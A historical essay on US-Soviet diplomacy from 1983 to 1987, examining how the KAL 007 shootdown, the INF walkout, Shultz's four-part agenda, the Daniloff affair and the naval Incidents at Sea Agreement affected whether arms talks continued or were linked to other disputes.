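Korean Air Lines flight 007 was flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage, with 246 passengers and 23 crew. It strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and flew over Soviet bases on the Kamchatka peninsula, then over Sakhalin island, where a Soviet fighter shot it down on 1 September. Sixty-one Americans died, including Congressman Lawrence McDonald.

The Soviet government at first said only that an unidentified aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On television on 5 September, Reagan condemned the attack as a crime against humanity, played a recording of the Soviet pilot, and said Moscow owed the world an apology. The next day the Soviet government admitted that its pilot had stopped the flight, but it called the airliner a spy plane and blamed Washington for the deaths.

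Reagan described the shootdown as normal Soviet procedure, but American intelligence analysts soon judged that the Soviets had probably not known the plane was civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. On 19 September, Vladimir Kryuchkov, a deputy chairman of the KGB, insisted in private to Erich Mielke, East Germany's security minister, that nobody would have fired on a known passenger plane. The Digital Archive's *Note about the Talks of Comrade Minister Erich Mielke* (1983) records the conversation. Kryuchkov had reason to defend his colleagues, but if he was right, suspending arms talks could not have deterred the attack. At most it might have pushed Soviet leaders to change their air-defence rules.

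### Who wanted to stop the talks?

Reagan discussed how to respond with his senior advisers on the evening of 2 September. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled in his memoirs, quoted by the State Department, that the "knee-jerk reaction" of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other hardliners was to stop all contacts. Others cited Kissinger's linkage and argued that Washington must not move forward in any field after an outrage in another. Two days later Weinberger again urged Reagan to cancel Shultz's coming meeting with Gromyko in Madrid.

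Thomas Simons, who ran the State Department's Soviet office, remembered Weinberger as also ready to freeze Soviet assets. Simons said Reagan himself decided that arms control would continue. Simons's account appears in ADST's *The Downing of KAL Flight 007* (2014), from an American archive of diplomats' oral histories.

Shultz mainly argued that the world was angry about the killing of air travellers and that Washington should not turn this into a quarrel between the superpowers. A strategy paper that Hill sent to the White House (*Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Hill)*) made the same point about penalties, recommending that the United States consult its allies fully and not be seen to be ahead of them. Breaking off arms talks would have put Washington well ahead of its allies, since West European governments wanted the talks to continue.

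Reagan also had a private reason for caution. He had written personally to Andropov, the Soviet leader, in early July, and according to Shultz very few people knew how much he wanted to develop the relationship. He also saw the Madrid meeting as a chance to confront Gromyko rather than as a reward. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) noted on 6 September that some advisers opposed the meeting but that Shultz should "eyeball" Gromyko about the airliner. He thought this might be the first time anyone had put Gromyko on the defensive.

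The penalties Reagan formally ordered, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 102*, mostly concerned aviation and did not include suspending arms talks. He let an agreement on transport cooperation lapse and sought an international boycott of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline. He also suspended discussions on new consulates and a new exchanges agreement. On 8 September his administration ordered Aeroflot to close its American offices. The sanctions over Poland had already stopped its flights to the United States.

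Kryuchkov told Mielke that these were "hollow sanctions" in fields of little importance. He had expected Reagan to restrict grain exports or pipeline equipment, and he noted that Reagan had immediately said the Geneva talks would continue.

Other governments also kept their penalties narrow. Thirteen of them, including Britain, West Germany and Japan, halted air services for two weeks to two months, according to a collection of Soviet records, the Digital Archive's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992). Japan had lost 28 citizens, but its prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, told his cabinet that he did not want the incident to affect the main areas of relations with Moscow.

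The penalties did not get Washington what it had demanded. The Soviet Union vetoed a UN Security Council resolution criticizing the shootdown and offered neither an apology nor compensation. NZPA's *U.S., Moscow begin talking again* reported that by the time Shultz and Dobrynin had resumed regular high-level discussions that autumn, American officials no longer seemed to regard those demands as an obstacle to better relations.

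### What the shootdown did damage

The Geneva talks reopened on 6 September. American officials also kept preparing for START. *Attendance List for National Security Council Meeting, September 10, 1983* (Cleveland, 1983), a staff memorandum, shows that they had scheduled a meeting that week on the "build-down," a new proposal under which each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones. At the end of the month the two alliances resumed their talks in Vienna on conventional forces in central Europe. Disputes over troop numbers and verification had already stalled those talks.

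But Shultz had planned more than the formal talks. In late August, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* proposed using the Madrid meeting to preview new American flexibility on intermediate-range missiles. Shultz would also offer to discuss changes to the START proposal when he met Gromyko again in New York three weeks later, if Soviet leaders took similar steps. A visit by Gromyko to Washington might follow. Shultz hoped that holding two meetings so close together would force Soviet officials to make decisions in the weeks between.

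The shootdown wrecked this plan. On 7 September Gromyko told the Madrid conference, a meeting of 35 countries on European security, that Soviet borders were sacred and that the flight was a "huge provocation." Shultz rebuked him when they met the next day, but Gromyko was defiant. Gromyko then cancelled his trip to New York, although American officials had offered to let him land at a military airfield near the city if he came in a Soviet military aircraft instead of an Aeroflot one. When Dobrynin told Assistant Secretary of State Richard Burt of the decision, Burt called it "an overreaction."

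Simons thought the shootdown froze relations into the election year of 1984, though that may be too strong given how much the missile dispute also contributed. Still, Reagan had protected the negotiators' meetings more successfully than the ministers' contacts, where the two governments might have agreed to give the negotiators new instructions.

### The missile dispute

The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, could reach every West European capital. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983. Meanwhile, the United States would offer to negotiate limits on such weapons, so allied governments could tell voters that they were seeking an agreement before accepting the missiles.

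Just before the INF talks opened in November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option," under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and older intermediate-range missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compares this to offering "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds." Reagan was asking the Soviets to give up existing weapons in exchange for ones NATO had not yet deployed.

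The negotiators came close to a compromise once, in July 1982, when Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a private plan during a walk in the woods outside Geneva. The United States would have given up the Pershing II, but both governments rejected the plan. Nitze later pointed out that during the two years of talks the Soviet force of SS-20s in Europe and Asia grew from about 140 to about 360.

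On 26 October 1983 Andropov threatened to end the talks if the deployment went ahead. He also offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 243 to about 140 and to stop adding them in Asia if NATO cancelled all its new missiles. In November the two negotiators discussed equal reductions, which would have left 120 SS-20s in Europe and still allowed no new American missiles. Washington told Nitze, its negotiator, to refuse. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that Soviet ambassadors then told West European governments that the idea was Nitze's, and suggests they hoped to influence the coming vote in the West German parliament.

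Soviet leaders still would not accept any new American missiles, and Washington would cancel its deployment only if the Soviet Union eliminated its SS-20s. This left no deal that both sides would accept, or, in Sebenius's terms, no zone of possible agreement.

West Germany's parliament voted for deployment on 22 November. The next morning Kvitsinsky met Nitze for 25 minutes and said that the Soviet side was "discontinuing the present round" and could not set a date for another. The two delegations exchanged gifts. On 24 November Andropov issued a statement announcing new Soviet deployments, including some intended to threaten the United States directly.

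Reagan said he was disappointed but did not believe the break would be permanent. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1983), he listed the negotiations still under way on strategic arms, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Two of those also soon stopped, according to the dates in The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology*.

| Talks | After the shootdown | After the missiles arrived | Resumed |
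|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | Reopened on 6 September | Soviet walkout on 23 November | March 1985, in a new three-part negotiation |
| Strategic arms (START) | Continued, with a new American proposal | Round ended on 8 December with no date for another | March 1985, in the same negotiation |
| Conventional forces in central Europe | Reopened at the end of September | Adjourned on 15 December with no date for another | March 1984 |
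| European security conference | Ended its Madrid meeting with an agreement | Met in Stockholm in January 1984 | No break |

### Why the missiles ended the talks

The shootdown had no bearing on how many missiles either side should have, so the two governments could denounce each other over it and still want the same things from the Geneva talks as before. The INF talks, however, were about the deployment. Soviet leaders were negotiating mainly to prevent it, and after the West German vote they no longer could. If they had stayed, they would have been bargaining over how many American missiles to accept, after insisting on zero for two years.

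The Soviets had also threatened to leave the talks. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that once the West German parliament approved the missiles, Soviet leaders had to carry out the threat or lose credibility. This is slightly overstated, because they chose to make the threat and could have responded only with new deployments of their own. But Andropov had repeated the threat in public less than a month before the vote, and backing down would have been humiliating.

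The comparison is imperfect because a different government was deciding each time whether to punish the other, Washington in September and Moscow in November. Kryuchkov's conversation with Mielke helps because it shows that Soviet leaders were already considering in September whether to leave the talks. Some of his colleagues were asking whether it made sense to negotiate if the missiles were coming anyway. He answered that the Soviet Union could not abandon the talks, because ordinary people would conclude that it did not want peace. The Soviet government thus stayed through the airliner crisis, while it could still hope to stop the missiles, and left when that hope was gone.

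A group of Soviet specialists at the State Department had foreseen much of this. In early September, Bosworth sent Shultz their paper on the shootdown in *Information Memorandum From the Chairman of the Policy Planning Council (Bosworth)*. They expected Soviet leaders to threaten more often to cut off talks, and to consider a dramatic exit "more in sorrow than in anger" to pressure Washington into bringing them back. They also believed that Soviet leaders took the angry Western rhetoric as a sign that the United States and its allies expected less public pressure to reach arms agreements. If that Soviet reading was right, the shootdown made it easier to deploy the missiles.

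The end of START is harder to explain by what the talks were about. Edward Rowny, the chief American negotiator, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, told him there would be no return to START until the two sides had resolved the INF problem. Soviet leaders were now practising linkage themselves, refusing to resume one negotiation to get their way in another.

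Soviet leaders did have a military argument for connecting the two sets of talks. A Pershing II in West Germany could hit Soviet territory, so a Soviet planner would count it as part of the American strategic force, however the negotiators classified it. Kryuchkov said in September that his government was discussing whether to merge the talks. Haas had described this kind of linkage, in which governments join issues because they have come to see them as one problem. But Soviet leaders also wanted to increase the pressure on Washington, and the military argument could have been a reason to negotiate over all the weapons together instead of stopping the talks.

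The conventional-force talks were less closely connected to the missiles and were interrupted for a shorter time. Soviet diplomats did not boycott the Stockholm conference, which was to discuss measures against surprise attack and gave them an audience of West European governments they still hoped to influence.

### Did keeping the talks open cost anything?

A sceptic could say that Reagan's restraint in September proves little, because there was no progress in Geneva to lose. The Foreign Service Journal calls the INF talks "ritualized time-fillers" and argues that Moscow was counting on NATO disunity while Washington waited to deploy its missiles. In a letter after the walkout, the Soviet Central Committee similarly accused the United States of using the talks to buy time.

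Shultz's August memorandum partly supports this view. He already expected the deployment to be "a serious political defeat" for Soviet leaders. He worried that allies would see no progress and press Washington for concessions, so he wanted the United States to show flexibility. NATO governments had promised their voters negotiations as well as missiles. If Reagan had walked out over the airliner, he would have put the deployment at risk and given Soviet leaders a propaganda victory when they badly needed one.

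So keeping the INF talks open served Reagan's plans and brought him little trouble beyond criticism from hardliners. This makes September 1983 a weaker test of compartmentalization than July 1978, when Vance went to Geneva during Shcharansky's trial with a treaty within reach. It is still some evidence, because Weinberger also knew about the deployment and wanted to stop the talks anyway. START also had a longer future than the INF talks, and Shultz told Dobrynin that autumn that START remained the centrepiece of arms control.

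Deadlock alone can't explain the walkout either. The INF talks had been going badly since 1981, but Soviet negotiators had kept coming. They left the day after the West German vote.

### The return to Geneva

The two governments kept meeting in 1984. On 18 January Shultz and Gromyko talked in Stockholm, where Gromyko said publicly that the missiles had "blasted away" the INF talks. Their private conversation was calmer; Shultz recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that they "were not yelling at each other" and called the meeting a huge moment. He raised the airliner only to propose a safer air route in the Far East. The hotline and the contacts between the two navies also continued.

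That summer, Soviet diplomats at several European embassies hinted to American colleagues that Gromyko would accept an invitation to Washington. Reagan's officials arranged special landing rights so that he would not cancel again. Gromyko met President Reagan for the first time on 28 September, and Time's *Holding Their Ground* (1984) reported no breakthroughs. But Soviet leaders had become more willing to talk to Washington while the American missiles were still arriving.

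By then they had another reason to talk, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme Reagan had announced in March 1983 to develop missile defences, partly in space. The State Department's *Preface* to its records of the period describes SDI as a major obstacle to restarting talks in 1984, because Soviet leaders feared it would militarize space. In January 1985 Shultz and Gromyko agreed in Geneva on a new negotiation with separate groups for strategic arms, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space. It opened on 12 March, the day after Gorbachev succeeded Konstantin Chernenko, who had led the country since Andropov's death.

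Soviet leaders lost more than they gained by leaving the nuclear arms talks. They gave up more than 15 months of negotiations, and Reagan could say throughout that he was ready to negotiate at any time, which was the impression Kryuchkov had feared. When Soviet negotiators returned, the American missiles were still in Europe, although Karpov had made settling the dispute over them a condition for resuming START.

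The Soviets' main gain was getting space defences onto the agenda. The walkout probably helped, because it let them ask for something in exchange for coming back. But they might have obtained this without leaving, since SDI affected the strategic forces the two sides were already discussing in START.

Rowny thought the deployment also helped the West, because Washington would never have reached a satisfactory INF treaty if Nitze had succeeded in trading away the Pershing II in 1982. The 1987 treaty did eliminate both the SS-20s and the American missiles, but only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. In the spring of 1985 the new talks were as stuck as the old ones. Shultz and Gromyko met in Vienna that May for more than six hours and apparently spent most of the time lecturing each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz, Gromyko Meet for 6 Hours and Apparently Lecture Each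 Other*.

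## How did Shultz's four-part agenda keep talks moving?

By the time he met Gromyko in Vienna in May 1985, Shultz had been raising the same four subjects with Soviet officials for more than two years: arms control, human rights, regional conflicts such as the war in Afghanistan, and bilateral matters such as consulates, grain and cultural exchange. He tried to cover all four whenever he met a Soviet official, and he did not normally make progress on one a condition for discussing another. Nixon's diplomats had also discussed several subjects in parallel, but Shultz was willing to keep negotiating on some subjects while others stalled for years.

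### Where the agenda came from

State Department historians treat NSDD 75, a directive on Soviet policy that Reagan signed on 17 January 1983, as the formal source of the agenda. The historian Stephan Kieninger traces the agenda to Shultz, who proposed a dialogue on the four subjects to Reagan that month. It offered something to both camps in the administration, since hardliners wanted Soviet leaders to answer for Afghanistan and the labour camps, and Shultz wanted regular talks.

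Kieninger connects Shultz's training as an economist with his interest in getting a process going. Shultz expected that solving small problems would make large ones easier, and he called the work "gardening" because he wanted to pull out weeds before they spread. In February he brought Dobrynin to the White House, expecting a short conversation, but Reagan talked for two hours. Reagan asked about two families of Pentecostal Christians who had taken refuge in the American embassy in Moscow in 1978, and promised not to boast if Soviet leaders let them emigrate.

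By mid-June Shultz had met Dobrynin about ten times. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a White House meeting on 15 June describes how specialists joined the first part of a session, as Nitze did for intermediate-range missiles, before Shultz and Dobrynin talked alone. Vice President George Bush thought the private part was more likely to produce results.

Shultz said he had achieved essentially nothing on Afghanistan, Poland or Central America, and the INF talks were stuck. But Soviet officials had shown some interest in two of four American proposals for confidence-building measures. One of the Pentecostals, Lydia Vashchenko, had left the Soviet Union, and her relatives had applied for visas. Shultz asked to add talks on cultural exchange and on new consulates in Kiev and New York, arguing that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from both.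 An American consulate in Kiev would collect intelligence that Washington could not easily get otherwise, while Soviet officials already had their UN mission in New York. Reagan approved and told him to raise all four subjects again at the next session.

That morning Shultz had presented the policy to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in testimony the State Department published as *U.S.-Soviet relations in the context of U.S. foreign policy*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz* reported that Shultz wanted "constructive dialogue" but would keep trying to force the Soviets to show restraint around the world. He also accused Soviet leaders of stretching treaties to the brink of violation and beyond.

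Reagan took up the theme himself in a speech on 16 January 1984, less than two months after the Soviet walkout. He said the United States was in its strongest position in years to build "a constructive and realistic working relationship" with Moscow (American Rhetoric, 1984). His three tasks were to reduce the use of force in regional conflicts, reduce armaments, and improve the working relationship. He included respect for citizens' rights in the third.

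### Why Shultz rejected strict linkage

Shultz gave his fullest public argument about linkage on 18 October 1984, at a centre for the study of Soviet behaviour in Los Angeles. He accepted that Washington would sometimes have to make progress on one subject depend on another. But he argued that doing so rigidly would let Soviet leaders control the pace of the relationship, because any outrage they committed would halt American diplomacy. He also argued that an agreement worth signing for its own benefits was worth keeping in all but exceptional circumstances. Most of the science agreements that earlier suspensions had curtailed would have passed that test.

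Shultz also discussed linkage in private. In *Handwritten Notes by Secretary of State Shultz*, Shultz (1986) summed up the Nixon-era version as the belief that a rising tide lifts all boats, and added that it "didn't work." As an example of Reagan's alternative, he cited sending negotiators back to Geneva at the height of the furor over the Korean airliner. He wrote that the corollary of Reagan's approach was that "we will pursue interests independently where it is to our advantage."

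In 1984 Shultz argued against suspending useful talks as a penalty. In 1986 he dismissed a different idea, Kissinger's hope that agreement on one issue would add momentum to the others. Yet his own diplomatic gardening depended on a mild version of that hope. The early record gave it little support. The Pentecostals left the Soviet Union in the summer of 1983, but the arms talks still collapsed that November.

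### The case against talking

Reagan had not always agreed with Shultz. Early in his presidency, according to Time's *To Rebuild the Image*, he said he preferred open linkage of the kind Senator Jackson practised. Several of his advisers still held that view. Weinberger told the June 1983 meeting that it would be inconsistent to discuss a summit while the Soviets remained in Afghanistan, Poland and Central America, and the meeting did not settle whether to hold one. William Clark, the national security adviser, and his staff preferred to keep up the pressure. William Casey, the director of the CIA, later doubted that Gorbachev was a reformer.

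The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points for Secretary of State Shultz*, written by his staff in March 1985, listed the objections he should expect. Some critics wanted to build up the American economy and leave the Soviet Union behind. Others thought that better relations meant détente, and that détente meant appeasement. A third group had opposed negotiating when the United States was weak and still opposed it now that the country was strong, because they thought negotiators always give things away. The staff suggested replying that Reagan did not need an agreement and so would not sign a bad one.

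Opponents could cite at least one case in which the wish for a summit may have led American officials to deny a man his freedom. In October 1985 a Ukrainian sailor, Miroslav Medvid, twice jumped from his ship near New Orleans, and American officials returned him to it. The Heritage Foundation's *Rhetoric vs. Reality* accused the State Department of doing so to avoid an incident before Reagan met Gorbachev in Geneva that November. Officials later interviewed Medvid and accepted his statement that he wanted to go home, though he might have said so out of fear.

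Shultz needed Reagan's support more than he needed to persuade the hardliners. In June 1983 he and Clark agreed that Shultz would meet Reagan weekly. He also gained an ally when Jack Matlock, a diplomat who favoured dialogue, became the National Security Council's main Soviet specialist. The hardliners kept resisting, and just before the Geneva summit someone leaked a letter in which Weinberger urged Reagan not to accept limits on SDI research. But the summit took place, and American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* notes that it covered regional conflicts, human rights and bilateral questions as well as arms.

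### The Daniloff affair

On 23 August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist working for the United Nations in New York, on spying charges. A week later the KGB jailed Nicholas Daniloff, the Moscow correspondent of *U.S. News & World Report*, as a spy. American officials described his arrest as retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Free Daniloff*.

At first Reagan's officials kept the affair apart from other business. Time's *Moscow Takes a Hostage* reported that talks with Soviet officials in Washington, which might prepare a second summit, went ahead on schedule. In mid-September each government released its prisoner into the custody of the other's embassy. Shultz would not call this a trade, telling reporters it was "an arrangement," and he still planned to meet Eduard Shevardnadze, Gromyko's successor as foreign minister, the following week (Los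 Angeles Times (1986)).

Washington did, however, link a meeting between the two leaders to Daniloff's case. When Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting with Reagan in Iceland, the Americans replied that it made no sense while the case was unresolved, Shultz recalled in Time's *It Could Be Useful*. Washington had also just ordered 25 employees of the Soviet UN mission to leave the country.

Shultz then brought Shevardnadze a set of steps from Reagan, which the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* on their meeting in New York records:

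- The Soviet Union would release Daniloff without trial.
- The United States would release Zakharov without trial 24 hours later.
- The Soviet Union would free Orlov and four or five others at the same time as Zakharov.
- The 25 UN employees would get one or two more weeks to leave.
- Reagan and Gorbachev would meet in Iceland around 11 October.

The two governments would publicly describe these steps as independent. Shevardnadze accepted the first two. He called Orlov a "gift" and refused to add other names. His instructions were to delay Orlov's release by a month, but he offered to persuade Moscow to free him in ten to fifteen days. He would not accept the expulsions without a Soviet reply, and insisted that they were a separate issue. Shultz answered that the issues were independent, as the two men had agreed, "but it was all one package."

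Daniloff flew out on 29 September. The next day, Zakharov pleaded no contest and left for Moscow. Within minutes of his release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zakharov Free, Flies Home; Iceland Summit Talks Set*, Shultz announced that Orlov would also be released and that Washington was relaxing the expulsions, and Reagan announced the Iceland meeting. UPI's *Strike on Qaddafi and Soviet Espionage* reported that Reagan maintained that only Orlov's release was connected with Zakharov's and that the Soviets had simply let Daniloff go. The Wall Street Journal's *After Daniloff* (1986) described Orlov's release as public-relations cover for jailing an American journalist.

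The private record contradicts Reagan. He had proposed freeing the two men a day apart, in a single list of steps that ended with a summit date. This was a trade, and making the summit wait for Daniloff's release was linkage. Lower-level arms talks remained compartmentalized, and specialists kept meeting throughout. The trade worked because both leaders wanted the summit and could deliver what they promised, as American and Soviet leaders had over Berlin in 1971. Describing each step as independent also helped, because neither government had to admit a concession, whereas Brezhnev would have had to admit one after Jackson's announcement.

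The critics had a point about the concession, because Soviet officials had recovered an accused spy by arresting an innocent man and might expect to do it again. The expulsions also resumed after the summit, though neither side broke off the arms talks in Geneva. In October the Soviet government expelled five American diplomats, Washington expelled 55 Soviet diplomats, and the Soviet government then expelled five more Americans and withdrew 260 Soviet employees from the American embassy and consulate.

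### Gorbachev's package

At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, it was Gorbachev who insisted on linkage. His package offer had three main parts: the two countries would halve their strategic weapons, remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and promise for ten years not to leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. During those ten years, the United States would have to confine its testing of space-based defences to laboratories.

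Reagan and Gorbachev came close on the first two parts. *U.S. Foreign Policy Achievements and Challenges* (1986), a State Department address from the same week, describes agreement on cutting strategic arms by 50% over five years. It adds that the United States was willing to delay deploying SDI for ten years but not to stop developing it. Reagan refused the laboratory limit, and because Gorbachev would not divide the package, they signed nothing.

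Soviet leaders had a military reason to tie strategic cuts to missile defence. *Negotiating Primacy* reports an American estimate that in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24%. Land-based missiles in fixed silos were becoming easier to destroy in a first strike, and a defence could stop some of those that survived. Cuts would make that problem worse. In a hypothetical example, a defence able to stop 400 warheads would let through 1,600 of 2,000, but only 200 of 600. A Soviet general could reasonably refuse such a cut without limits on the defence.

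That reasoning did not apply to the SS-20s. They could not reach most of the United States, so a shield over America would not have made them less useful. At Geneva in 1985, Gorbachev had endorsed the idea of an interim INF agreement. He probably put INF back into the package for leverage, expecting West European governments to press Reagan to give up SDI testing to get a missile deal.

Reagan did not give way, and on 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that INF could be settled separately. His adviser Yakovlev had urged him to divide the package. Sakharov, newly back in Moscow, had urged the same, and told an international forum that month that SDI would never work well enough to justify holding up reductions. Without the demand on SDI, an INF deal was again acceptable to both sides.

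Western officials then raised connections of their own. When Gorbachev also offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles, some NATO strategists worried that this would leave Western Europe more exposed to the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces. In May Gorbachev complained of "an endless chain of more and more linkages." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Linkages of Strategy* (1987) replied that the connections existed whether or not negotiators recognised them, and that working on each piece independently was "the approach of a mechanic." The objection was serious because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's advantage in troops and tanks, but allied governments decided they could accept the risk.

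Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to Kieninger, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by June 1991.

Strategic cuts remained tied to SDI. After the signing, reporters asked Reagan whether his latest understanding with Gorbachev resolved the question or postponed it, and he said, "It resolves it." But The Harvard Crimson (1987) reported that Shultz told allied ministers Soviet leaders had given no assurance that they would sign a strategic treaty without limits on SDI. Shultz was right, as Soviet leaders did not drop the condition until September 1989. The two countries signed the START treaty in July 1991.

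### Human rights at the same table

Reagan's officials kept criticising Soviet conduct throughout these negotiations. In a speech at the United Nations two months before the Geneva summit, Shultz accused the Soviet Union of tyranny and religious persecution, but also promised to "more than match" any Soviet goodwill at the summit (Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Assails Kremlin on Long List of Issues*). A Reagan administration veteran explains in The Forward's *What if They Can't Be Cowed Into Submission* that the administration wanted to change Soviet behaviour, and could not do that if it refused to talk when Soviet leaders behaved badly.

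Human rights also had officials and meeting time separate from arms control. At Reykjavik, one group of officials worked overnight on arms while another, under Assistant Secretary of State Rozanne Ridgway and the Soviet diplomat Alexander Bessmertnykh, dealt with human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral matters. Soviet officials there accepted human rights as a regular subject of discussion, after long calling it interference in their internal affairs. In April 1987, while in Moscow for talks on missiles, Shultz attended a Passover seder with refuseniks at the American embassy.

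Shultz brought up named people at each meeting, so Soviet officials had to answer for them and could win goodwill by releasing one. Ford, by contrast, had avoided Solzhenitsyn to protect détente, which left Soviet leaders with no American request to consider. During the Daniloff negotiations, Shultz gave Shevardnadze the names of David Goldfarb and Ida Nudel, who were both ill. Shevardnadze refused to make them part of the deal but promised to look at the lists himself. Goldfarb left the Soviet Union within a month and Nudel a year later.

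However, the Soviet government could still refuse American requests without losing its arms talks, as it had in Shcharansky's case. Jewish emigration did not begin to recover until 1987, although American officials raised it constantly. Regular pressure gave Gorbachev a list of things to do once he wanted better relations, but it had not persuaded his predecessors to do many of them.

### How much was Gorbachev's doing?

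| Subject | June 1983 | December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | No progress on INF, slight movement elsewhere | INF Treaty signed; strategic cuts still tied to SDI |
| Human rights | One Pentecostal free, other cases pending | Sakharov at home, Orlov and Shcharansky abroad; Jewish emigration up to 8,155 that year |
| Regional conflicts | Essentially nothing | Soviet troops still in Afghanistan |
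| Bilateral matters | Grain talks offered | Exchange and space agreements restored |

Washington followed much the same agenda in both years. The largest change between them was Gorbachev's rise to power, which explains the timing better than anything Shultz did. Gorbachev also made the decisive moves on INF by dividing the package and accepting the elimination of missiles his predecessors had refused to give up. Shultz acknowledged part of this in early 1988, when he said that Soviet leaders were re-examining their interests "as a result of necessity," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Says U.S., Soviets May Be Nearing Better Ties*.

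The necessity was partly economic and predated Gorbachev. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* reviews evidence that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before 1985. Another explanation is Western strength. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, Shultz long maintained that the turning point was West Germany's decision to accept the Pershing II. The deployment gave Washington missiles to trade away, but it does not explain why Soviet leaders waited four more years to make the trade.

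The agenda kept American policy from blocking the talks. When Reagan signed the INF Treaty, Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for eight years, and Gorbachev had not yet announced a date for their withdrawal. Under the rule Weinberger proposed in June 1983, Reagan could not have discussed a summit with Gorbachev, let alone held three. Because of the regular meetings, American positions were also ready when Gorbachev began to accept them. The United States had proposed the zero option in 1981, and in April 1987, weeks after Gorbachev separated INF from the package, Shultz was in Moscow to negotiate the details.

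## Why did the military incident-prevention agreements survive?

In May 1973, a year after Nixon's Moscow summit, American and Soviet admirals met in Washington to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. They met every year for the next decade, even after the invasion of Afghanistan, when Carter was cutting most official contacts. They also met in 1984, when there were no nuclear arms talks. A political quarrel is known to have disrupted the meeting schedule only once during the Cold War, in 1985.

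The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required these meetings. It was one of several incident-prevention agreements. These set up rules and contacts to stop encounters between armed forces from escalating, but did not limit the forces themselves.

### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s the most dangerous encounters were in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars. More than a hundred airmen died in the resulting clashes, according to *Incidents at Sea* (McKinney, 2019), a review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler. Satellites later took over some of this reconnaissance, but the Soviet navy was growing, and its ships began to follow American ones around the world.

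Crews on both sides played chicken, bumped each other's ships, flew low over decks, aimed weapons in mock attacks and shone searchlights at each other's bridges. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of another carrier, USS Essex, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) describes both events. A captain who saw a missile launcher turn towards his ship had very little time to decide whether the threat was real.

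The United States had proposed talks that spring, shortly before the bomber crashed. Soviet leaders accepted in November 1970, apparently because they feared that their young, inexperienced officers might start a confrontation. Naval officers did most of the negotiating, in two nine-day sessions that attracted little political attention, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The second session ended in Washington on 17 May 1972, nine days after Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong harbour. The two governments signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May.

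### The rules and how the navies enforced them

A summary by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, lists the main obligations:

- Ships stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and do not obstruct the other navy's formations.
- Ships carrying out surveillance keep a safe distance and do not embarrass or endanger the ships they are watching.
- Captains use standard international signals when manoeuvring near each other.
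- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots approach with caution and do not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each government normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans preferred general rules of conduct and promised that the two sides could return to the question of distance, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. In 1973 the two governments added a ban on mock attacks against merchant ships and other non-military vessels.

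If a captain reported a violation, his navy complained through the naval attachés, the naval officers posted at each country's embassy. The two navies then reviewed the year's incidents at an annual meeting that alternated between the two capitals. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation in 1973, told its members not to posture, boast or look for secrets, and to accept that the Soviets might be right (quoted in Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

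John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when American officers noticed a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next review meeting "and those practices stopped." The Americans also changed their own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

### How many incidents did it prevent?

Pedrozo gives the most specific figures, writing that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He took them from a 2009 commentary by a retired admiral, and it is unclear what the admiral counted as an incident. According to Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, Winkler's chronology lists only about 250 hostile encounters for the whole period before the agreement. At 100 a year, the two navies would have passed that total in less than three years, so the two counts must use different definitions.

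Any count of incidents also depends on how often the fleets met and what captains chose to report. The agreement gave captains a new reason to report incidents, since their complaints might now have some effect. Most of the evidence is American, and McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers would have blamed the same side for the same incidents.

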